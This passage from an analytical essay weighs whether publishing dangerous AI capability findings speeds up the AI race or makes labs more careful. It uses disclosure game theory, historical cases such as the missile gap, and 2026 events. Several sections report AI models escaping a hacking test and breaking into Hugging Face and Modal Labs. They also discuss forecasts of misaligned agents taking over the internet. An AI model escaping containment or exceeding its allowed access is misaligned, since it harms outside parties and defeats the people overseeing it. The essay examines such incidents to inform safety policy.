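A's return from publishing is the value it places on a lower risk of accidents, plus any outside reward. Verifying the evidence and removing sensitive details reduces A's payoff, in the example by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. If B then pursues, A loses 3 if it has reached the milestone and 1 if it has not, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose. Two labs with identical evidence may therefore make different choices.

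Suppose the return is 4 and B always pursues. An advanced lab would publish only if its cost were below 1, which happens one time in 12. A less advanced lab would publish if its cost were below 3, which happens one time in four. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, which is below B's threshold of 60%, so B would do better to ignore them.

But if B never pursued, both kinds of lab would publish at the same rate. Advanced labs would then issue 70% of the warnings, and B would want to pursue after all. The only stable outcome is between these extremes. B pursues after 60.61% of warnings, and among labs with dangerous findings, 18.18% of the advanced ones and 28.28% of the others publish. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced labs, which leaves B indifferent between pursuing and waiting.

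The result holds even though companies do not make decisions at random. Ding also considers a case where A does not know how much its rival would lose by hurrying. The rival pursues if it would lose little and waits if it would lose a lot, so A faces much the same uncertainty as if the rival chose at random. Advanced labs still publish less often in this case.

In Ding's explanation, a lab can stay silent even if it trusts its evidence and cares about safety. Published warnings would then underrepresent the labs with the most valuable leads, whose findings may be the ones defenders most need to see.

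### What rewards for publishing do

In Ding's example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, and pursuit raises that probability by 4 points. At a return of 4, pursuit adds about 2.4 points per warning on average, so each warning lowers the risk by almost 0.6 points. Only about 4% of all projects lead to a warning, so the overall risk falls by 0.0244 points from a starting level of 3.6%.

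When the return is 7, more labs publish, but B pursues every time. Each warning then raises the risk by one point, and the overall risk rises by 0.0767 points. An auditor who checked the quality of the warnings but not the rival's schedule would miss this harm, because the warnings would still be accurate and the share from advanced labs would have risen only from 60% to 60.87%.

In both cases, most of the return is a reward from outside the lab, which could be a payment, legal protection or good publicity. This reward is worth 3.25 or 6.25, while Lab A's own interest in avoiding an accident is worth only 0.75. The overall risk is lowest at a return of 2.475. Below that, too many labs stay silent because they ignore the harm an accident would do to others. Above 4.95, the extra pursuit makes warnings worse than having none.

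Compulsory publication does even worse with these numbers. If every lab with a dangerous finding had to publish it, B would always pursue and the overall risk would rise by 0.2 points. This result assumes that pursuit adds more risk than defenders remove. If defenders cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, compulsory publication would lower the overall risk by 0.2 points. Whether a warning helps therefore depends on how much defenders can do with it, and if nobody can act on a finding, there is little to offset the pursuit it may cause.

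### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose A can also report to defenders privately, without B learning of it. Ding assumes that a private report reaches fewer defenders and so cuts the risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the same outside reward, A gets a return of 3.75 from a private report, compared with 4 from a public warning.

An advanced lab now gives up only 0.25 by reporting privately, whereas it loses 3 if it publishes and B pursues. If B pursued more than 8.33% of public warnings (0.25/3), every advanced lab would report privately. Only less advanced labs would then publish warnings, and B would have no reason to pursue them. In equilibrium, B therefore pursues 8.33% of public warnings, down from 60.61%.

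About two thirds of the advanced labs that report still do so publicly, and advanced labs still issue 60% of public warnings. More labs of both kinds report because they have less to fear. The table compares the arrangements in Ding's example.

| Return from a public warning | Public warnings that lead to pursuit | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11.4% | −0.020 |
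| 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel as well | 8.3% | −0.159 |

With the same numbers, the confidential channel alone would produce a fall of 0.125 points. That is much better than public warnings alone but not as good as having both, because some findings would reach fewer defenders. If confidential reporting were also compulsory, the fall would be 0.4 points, the largest of all.

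These gains depend on secrecy and on labs continuing to look for danger. If the channel leaked, B would get the news it wants. A lab that must report whatever it finds may run fewer tests, and Ding acknowledges that compulsory rules can change which evaluations companies run.

### Why unrewarded warnings lower the risk

Ding shows that if a lab's only benefit from a warning is a lower risk of accidents, voluntary warnings always lower the expected risk in this model, even though some lead others to pursue the capability. This follows because such a lab would choose to warn only when it expects the warning to lower the risk.

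In the example, a lab counts an accident as a loss of 25, so a warning that lowers the risk by 3 percentage points is worth 0.75 to it. If pursuit were certain, the extra 4 points of risk would be a loss of 1, and a lab with no other reward for publishing would stay silent. Such a lab publishes only if pursuit is unlikely enough that the warning makes an accident less likely overall. Because it also bears the burden of reporting and any loss of its lead, its decision to publish shows that it expects a real gain in safety.

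This is a good reply to the view that a warning must be counterproductive if it provokes a rival, but it needs strong assumptions. The lab has to know how well defenders will respond and how likely its rival is to pursue the capability. An accident also has to hurt the lab in the same way whether it was caused by a lack of defences or by a rival's haste. If the warning protects the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangers strangers, the lab may publish even though doing so raises the total risk.

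The most doubtful assumption is that the lab gets nothing else out of publishing. Anthropic's warning about Mythos brought it attention and gave large companies a reason to become its partners. In Ding's terms, these are outside rewards, so the guarantee does not cover this case. The company's willingness to publish is therefore not enough to show that the warning was safe, though the warning did not necessarily raise the risk, because moderate rewards are helpful in the example.

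When the return is very small, there is also a less hopeful equilibrium in which every lab stays silent because each expects B to read any warning as a sign of progress. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile, since less advanced labs lose little from pursuit and have the most to gain by speaking first.

### How real warnings differ from the models

In Ding's model, a warning proves only that a danger exists, but real disclosures usually report performance too. Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning about Mythos, so competitors could tell whether the lab had advanced.

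Publication need not become more dangerous when warnings reveal a lab's progress. Suppose every warning in Ding's example also showed whether A had reached the milestone. B would pursue every advanced lab that published and no others. At a return of 4, only 8% of advanced labs with dangerous findings would publish, down from 18%. But the share of warnings that led to pursuit would fall from 61% to 37%, and accident risk would fall about twice as much as before. Defenders would, however, receive even fewer warnings from the most advanced labs. That loss matters more in reality than in the model, where every warning is equally useful.

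A competitor may also react to progress when no lab has published a warning. Ding cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is better evidence that labs chase each other's progress than anything in the public record about Mythos. But the rumours were about mathematics, and starting a project quickly doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety work. The episode also suggests that a confidential channel could become much less useful if even a rumour got out.

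None of these models includes legislators. In Ding's model, defenders respond to a warning and a rival draws conclusions from it, but nobody uses it to pass a testing law, ban exports or block regulation. Such reactions could outweigh all the effects in the table. Ding does not count the benefit if a warning leads every lab to improve its safeguards, or the harm if it persuades a government to drop safety rules. Labs may also have learned from the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 that a frightening finding can lead to restrictions, which would give them less reason to publish the next one.

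*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats governments as players, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, it allows a disaster to be much worse than losing the race. If both governments fear a loss of control enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. Findings could help to create that fear, so a warning might end a race instead of starting one. But at lower levels of fear, each government will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, and both are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and so would welcome their conclusion.

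The models by Ding and by Emery-Xu and colleagues also have only two competitors, whereas a real warning reaches many labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. That could explain why a lab might sincerely warn about AI, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep racing in the meantime. It also suggests that one more warning may not add much pressure when many labs are competing, as in the five-team column of the earlier table.

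Real competitors also respond to each other over time, which can make openness more valuable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm's capabilities outpace safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is high enough, each firm may be willing to slow down as long as it sees the other doing the same. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder to keep both slow.

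Visibility does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. But when firms have only moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster detection can at first make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. In both models, firms need to see a rival's pace or its decision to stop. An occasional warning about one dangerous ability reveals this poorly, and regular reports on progress inside the labs would do it better.

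There is a little evidence on whether people behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game and let them choose between safe moves of one step and unsafe moves of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate gain but raised a player's own risk of a setback. Among the 338 participants analysed, players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after their opponent did. For players who were level and had just played safe, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of choosing an unsafe move by a factor of about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

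This fits the idea that news about a rival's position affects safety. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these results through exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered predictions. Participants risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. They could also always see what their opponent had done, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

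All the numbers in Ding's example are illustrative, and small changes can reverse the advice. If confirming the danger raised B's loss from hurrying by 4 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.7 and B would never pursue, whatever reward labs got for publishing. Nobody has measured that loss for a real lab, or how decisive the real AI race is. In a plain-language summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

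## Has publication sped up the race or made people more careful?

A published finding has sped up the race if it led a lab or a government to spend more, move a date earlier or cut safety work. It has made people more careful if it led someone to delay a model, do more safety work or pass a rule. In both cases, the change counts only if it would not have happened without the publication. Speeches alone do not count, although a speech can help explain a later decision.

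It is hard to show that a publication changed what a lab did, because people learn about new capabilities in many other ways. Suppose a lab planned in March to start training a model in October, read a rival's report in April, and then started in September. The report may have brought the date forward by a month, or the lab's chips may have arrived early. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the March plan, the reason for the change and ideally a similar lab that never saw the report. Outsiders rarely have any of these for AI. Older cases are easier to judge because historians have read many of the private documents.

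### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Weeks later the Gaither committee gave President Eisenhower a secret report that urged much more spending on missiles and shelters, and newspapers soon obtained its contents. American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Columnists and Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open.

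Eisenhower doubted there was a gap. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed few signs of a large Soviet force, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. So the public saw the alarming figures but not the best evidence against them. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles, still above the true number of four.

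The build-up continued anyway. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, yet in March Kennedy asked for more missile submarines and a doubling of Minuteman production capacity. By 1967 America had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. That year McNamara said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

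McNamara approved the missiles, so his statement is unusually direct evidence that a mistaken belief changed spending. But he was describing a fear of what the Soviets might build, which lasted longer than the false claim about what they already had. He also wanted to discourage a new round of building when he made the statement. The historian Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), put more weight on domestic politics, such as bargaining between the White House, the air force and Congress.

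The missile gap is a better argument against publishing bad estimates than against publishing in general, because accurate figures would have calmed the debate. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger.

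The comparison with AI is imperfect because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to measure a model's abilities. The missile estimates were also guesses about an enemy, whereas most AI findings come from repeatable tests. Britain's AISI could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it cannot check a claim about an unreleased model in Beijing. Claims about rivals' unreleased models are the most likely to cause another false alarm like the missile gap.

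### The papers that disappeared

Withholding research can also reveal a secret programme. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission from their journals so that Germany would not learn from them. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to a discovery he had helped make two years earlier. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

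In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. Flerov's letter may not have had much to do with this, because Soviet spies had obtained a secret British report on the bomb a year earlier. The programme also stayed fairly small until August 1945. Two weeks after America destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. By then the United States had published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the weapon, and the Soviets soon translated it.

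Flerov's inference shows that withholding research does not necessarily hide it from an expert who knows what to look for. But Hiroshima affected Soviet conduct much more than the missing papers did. Once everyone knew that a bomb could work, Stalin could commit far more people and money to building one.

Flerov could draw his conclusion only because physicists had been publishing steadily and then stopped. A lab that has never reported a certain kind of test reveals nothing by leaving it out. But AI labs now publish a system card with nearly every major model, so a card without its usual section on hacking would attract attention. A rival can also use a released AI model and train on its answers, whereas a country trying to build a bomb could not get a rival's bomb to study. Withholding a report about a model already on sale therefore hides much less than withholding a physics paper did.

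### Al-Qaeda's memo

In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's ally and later his successor, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell, and described it in The Atlantic in 2004.

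American officials had often given such warnings. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington's population. Al-Zawahiri was clearly describing warnings of this kind, though there is no evidence that he had this broadcast in mind.

The memo nearly passes the strict test. Al-Zawahiri named publicity as a cause in a private document, where he had little reason to lie, and al-Qaeda then acted. It set aside a few thousand dollars, later recruited people with scientific training and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. It had not produced a usable biological weapon when the American invasion ended the project in 2001.

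*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) estimates the harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts times the success rate times the severity of an attack. The warnings seem to have caused an attempt, but they did not give al-Qaeda the skill to succeed. A capable AI model might also raise the success rate, which would make the same kind of publicity more dangerous.

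Al-Zawahiri was responding to the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A headline that anyone can build a virus with a chatbot repeats that claim, while a report that novices still failed in the laboratory contradicts it. The comparison applies only to small groups that might otherwise never have considered such a weapon. It has little bearing on the race between America and China, because both governments already know that AI might be useful for hacking.

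### The case that disclosures accelerate racing

The strongest argument that publication has sped up the race is that rivals, along with their investors and governments, learn from the reports that a capability is possible and roughly how far behind they are. This holds even if the reports don't explain how to build anything. Rivals no longer risk spending a fortune on something that cannot work, just as Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb was possible.

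A week after the Mythos announcement, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that leading AI companies tend to reproduce each other's abilities within months. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, he predicted that efforts to contain models like Mythos would probably fail and that countries would compete furiously for scarce AI security resources.

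Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concedes part of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a safety-minded company has more influence if it leads the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission is more credible because it counts against his own company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to join it.

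Both are writing about building strong models, not publishing findings about them. But a rival has to learn somehow that Anthropic is ahead. When a lab sells a model, competitors can test it themselves, so they learn little from the published results. Mythos was not for sale, so most competitors had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI published. Restricting a dangerous model may therefore make the report about it more important to rivals.

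Frightened or impressed officials could add money and political pressure. In the 2025 collection that Kreps contributed to, the security researcher Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. If they think a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, they might even attack first. An exaggerated finding could therefore do as much damage as an accurate one.

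Some reactions have also been fast, such as OpenAI's start on the Navier–Stokes problem and 360 Security's alternative to Mythos. But neither example includes budgets or schedules from both before and after a dangerous-capability finding.

Without such records, an outsider can easily get the order of events wrong. Goldstein repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI was reportedly already finalising a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos. If OpenAI had released that model in October, an observer who believed the six-month figure might have concluded that the announcement prompted OpenAI to build it.

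Publication most plausibly has modest effects, such as a release two weeks early or a few more researchers working on hacking. It is harder to believe that a report would persuade a leading lab to build stronger AI, since the lab was already trying to do that.

A published finding can change beliefs about timing without determining what people do next. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that many forecasters revised their expectations in November 2026 after a report by METR, the non-profit evaluator. In the same period, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave talks about very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Someone else with the same forecast could decide to race because the winner would emerge soon.

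### The case that disclosures build caution

In July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training after its models escaped from a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman said the incident forced the pause. The pause changed OpenAI's schedule, but publication did not cause it, because OpenAI would have had to deal with the incident even if the public had never heard of it.

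Publication matters more for other labs, legislators and outside researchers, who could learn from OpenAI's mistake only if someone told them about it. The best argument that publication makes people more careful is therefore that competitors can hear about one company's failure and change their conduct before they have a worse one.

#### The July letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

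Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. They argued that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The statement cites no findings. It refers to the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which many signatories could judge from their own work. In a personal comment, however, Dawn Song of Meta cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Test results therefore influenced at least some signatories, although both Song and Rahtz do such tests themselves and did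 not need published results.

The incident may have brought in more signatures, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Organising more than a thousand employees at rival companies takes time, so the organisers may well have been working on the letter before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

#### Amodei's September essay

The clearest link between a publication and a change in conduct is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, for which he linked to published accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. The second was the Hugging Face incident, for which he linked to an investigation METR published on 26 August.

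Amodei argued that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and wrote that every leading lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee.
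- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by the end of November it had begun working with the evaluators. The step adds a safety check, and Amodei, who ordered it, cites a published investigation as one of his reasons. Because the incident happened at a competitor, he probably learned many of the details from what OpenAI and METR published.

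This link doesn't prove that the publications led to the proposal. Hugging Face knew about the break-in and could have made it public if OpenAI had not. Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing in June, before the incident, so he may have been looking for an occasion to propose more oversight. The publications probably made the proposal more urgent and easier to defend. It seems less likely that Anthropic would have done nothing without them.

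*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing the essay on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. The endorsements show at most that the idea of a slowdown had become respectable among the labs' leaders.

#### The November plan and the training delay

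On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Labs would have to assess risks when they start to train a new leading model or use it internally, submit models to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei said this was needed mainly because AI is progressing so quickly, passing human ability "in domain after domain".

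Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

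The delay would have a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run waits.

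A mandatory wait after every new AI model would slow progress more, because the delays would add up. The table shows how far different measures would push back two milestones in the group's model.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, repeated for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait, repeated for each new model | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

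Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two". These estimates all depend on one model of a process that has barely started, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

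The delay meets part of the test for caution, since Anthropic says it moved a date for safety. But Amodei attributes the delay to a higher internal standard, not a published finding. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company had finished training a set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot answer that without seeing the original schedule, though the embedded evaluators might be able to.

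#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron agreed on the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) singles out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to build ways of shutting them down. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents.

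The declaration builds on earlier summits, commitments and a UN Security Council meeting, and cites no capability finding. The year's hacking results and the July incident may have made leaders more willing to sign, but only the timing and the choice of risks suggest this.

Reports differ on who signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı) reported that the declaration was open to new signatories, which probably explains the additional countries. Neither list included the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

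The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked force, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The declaration will have made people more careful only if a signatory tests, delays or shuts down a model that it would otherwise have left alone. The promise to publish more findings is specific enough for outsiders to check.

#### Trump's change of tone

President Trump at first responded to the September call for a slowdown with talk of winning a race. The day after Amodei's essay, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI and told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Ten days later, before a summit with Xi Jinping, he said that China and America both opposed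 guardrails and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

By November Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as rules did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

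Trump cited no test result in these quoted remarks. The CBS interview came out days after the midterm elections, which gave him a political reason to mention Democrats. He also still treated AI as a race, since he accepted guardrails only if China did not pull ahead.

Trump's government was more cautious than his speeches suggested. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

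#### How strong are the links?

| Event in 2026 | What changed apart from words | Link to a published finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, July | Training stopped for a time. | None needed, because OpenAI was reacting to its own incident. |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Nothing yet | The statement cites none. One signatory's comment cites two hacking tests. |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic. | Amodei cites METR's investigation and the labs' accounts of AI speeding up research. |
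| Paris Call, 9 November | Nothing yet | The text cites earlier summits. Only the timing suggests a link. |
| Trump's softer tone, November | No new rule | He cites none in the quoted remarks. Only the timing suggests a link. |
| Amodei's plan, 30 November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. | Amodei argues mainly from the general pace of progress. |
| Anthropic's training delay, November to January | A training run starts at least six weeks later. | Amodei cites a higher safety standard and says no incident was behind it. |

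### Other explanations for the same events

Timing is an especially poor guide to whether a report caused a decision, because important findings came out so often. Labs and testers published them in April, July, August, September and November 2026, so almost any decision in the second half of the year came within weeks of one. A reader could connect a slowdown or a spending increase to whichever report came just before it.

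AI was also improving quickly whether or not anyone wrote about it. Employees who signed the July letter could watch AI take over parts of their jobs, and executives could see the next model before the public did. A person inside a lab might therefore become more frightened or more ambitious just as the lab publishes a finding, without either causing the other.

Money affects schedules more directly than most reports do. A lab trains its next model when it has the chips and the funds, and releases it when customers or competitors make waiting expensive. Caution can also benefit a company financially. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November plan. That one morning's rise shows that a company can announce a delay without losing much, though it does not show that Amodei slowed down to please investors.

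A larger lead may also have made the delay easier. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that American labs worried less about China after making their models harder to copy. If so, both better security and fear of AI contributed to the announcement.

Rivals would have learned a lot without any official report. The press described Mythos before Anthropic announced it. Goldstein notes that Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code online on 31 March, a week before the announcement, though code is not the same as a trained model. Victims can disclose attacks, and armies reveal what AI can do when they use it. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI because they demonstrate new capabilities.

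This means that publication changes less than it seems to, which weakens both the argument that it has sped up the race and the argument that it has made people more careful. But a rumour is a poor substitute for a test report, because nobody is responsible for correcting it. If a lab stays silent about a capability that leaks anyway, its rivals hear the alarming part without the caveats, much as Americans did in the late 1950s.

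### Where the evidence points

Publication has probably made some people in AI more careful. The best example is Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators after accounts of another company's failure were published. Anthropic's chief executive cited those accounts as part of the reason. The effect so far is small, and much of the other evidence for caution consists of promises.

Publication may also have made labs or governments hurry, but no one has shown that a published AI finding changed a schedule or a budget. Public news about a weapon has led to large build-ups before, as with Hiroshima and the missile gap, and the labs have the same motives to keep up with each other.

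Counting the examples on each side could mislead, because labs keep rushed decisions private but announce when they postpone a model for safety, since they can expect praise for it. The public record may therefore overstate how much publication has made labs more careful.

Governments have a different bias. They often boast about speed and keep their worries secret, as American officials did when they talked to China in September, so the public record may exaggerate how much they are racing. The export controls of June 2026 show that a government alarmed by a capability can also restrict its own country's labs, at least for a few weeks.

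Another difficulty with the case for caution is that a successful warning can leave little visible change in policy. It may help people avoid the kind of disaster that would have persuaded governments to pass strict rules. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone and criminals had used it to empty a bank, Congress might have acted within weeks, though a panicked government might have chosen to race instead.

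### Studies that could separate the effects

The most useful evidence would be dated records of labs' plans from before a rival published a finding. Researchers could compare those plans with when training runs actually took place, how many chips went to hacking research and how many days were spent on safety tests. They would look for changes just after the finding and check whether labs close to the publisher changed more than labs that were far behind or working on something else.

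Suppose a close competitor cuts its testing from six weeks to four after a report, while a distant one cuts it from six to five. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the report's extra effect on the close competitor is about one of the two weeks it cut. The other week could reflect general pressure on the industry, or an effect of the report on everyone.

Embedded evaluators could collect such records if labs gave them access to old versions of their plans. They would need to publish only whether a change followed a rival's report and what reason managers gave at the time, not the plans themselves. Publicly traded companies report their spending regularly, but these figures are too broad to show why a particular model was released early.

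A lab chooses when to make a voluntary announcement, and it may do so because it has just pulled ahead, wants customers or expects a rival to publish first. If competitors then hurry, they may be responding to those conditions rather than to the announcement. Legal deadlines remove some of this choice, so California's transparency law, SB 53, could give researchers reports whose timing depends less on strategy.

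Researchers could compare how rivals behave after voluntary and compulsory reports of similar abilities. They would have to account for two complications: voluntary announcements attract more attention, and labs can still time a compulsory report by choosing when to release the model that triggers it. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, collecting enough cases might take years.

Researchers can measure how framing affects opinions by randomly assigning people different versions of the same information. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something similar in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), based on a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China in AI, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or only some background.

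The messages did little to change people's preferences. Participants on the whole weakly supported both more investment in military AI and cooperation with China, and many did not see the two as alternatives. This is a reason to doubt that one frightening report or one speech would lead the public to support an arms race. But the participants were ordinary adults who read a short text in 2018, when few of them had used a capable AI model. Also, none of the messages described a test of a dangerous ability.

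A more relevant experiment would give legislative staff a real finding, such as AISI's result for Mythos. One group would read it with the test conditions, another without them, and a third with a sentence about how close Chinese models were. Each person would then divide a fixed budget between faster development, defence and testing, a choice Zhang and Dafoe's participants did not have to make. The results would show how wording changes what advisers recommend, although a government's spending would also depend on many other things.

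## How could labs report dangerous capabilities without feeding the race?

A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its model has to decide what to disclose, to whom and when, and it can make each choice separately. It might give software companies full details today and the public a summary next month, or publish its scores at once and withhold the attack method. The lab can't stop a politician from misusing a result, but these choices can make some misuses harder.

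### Test conditions and failures

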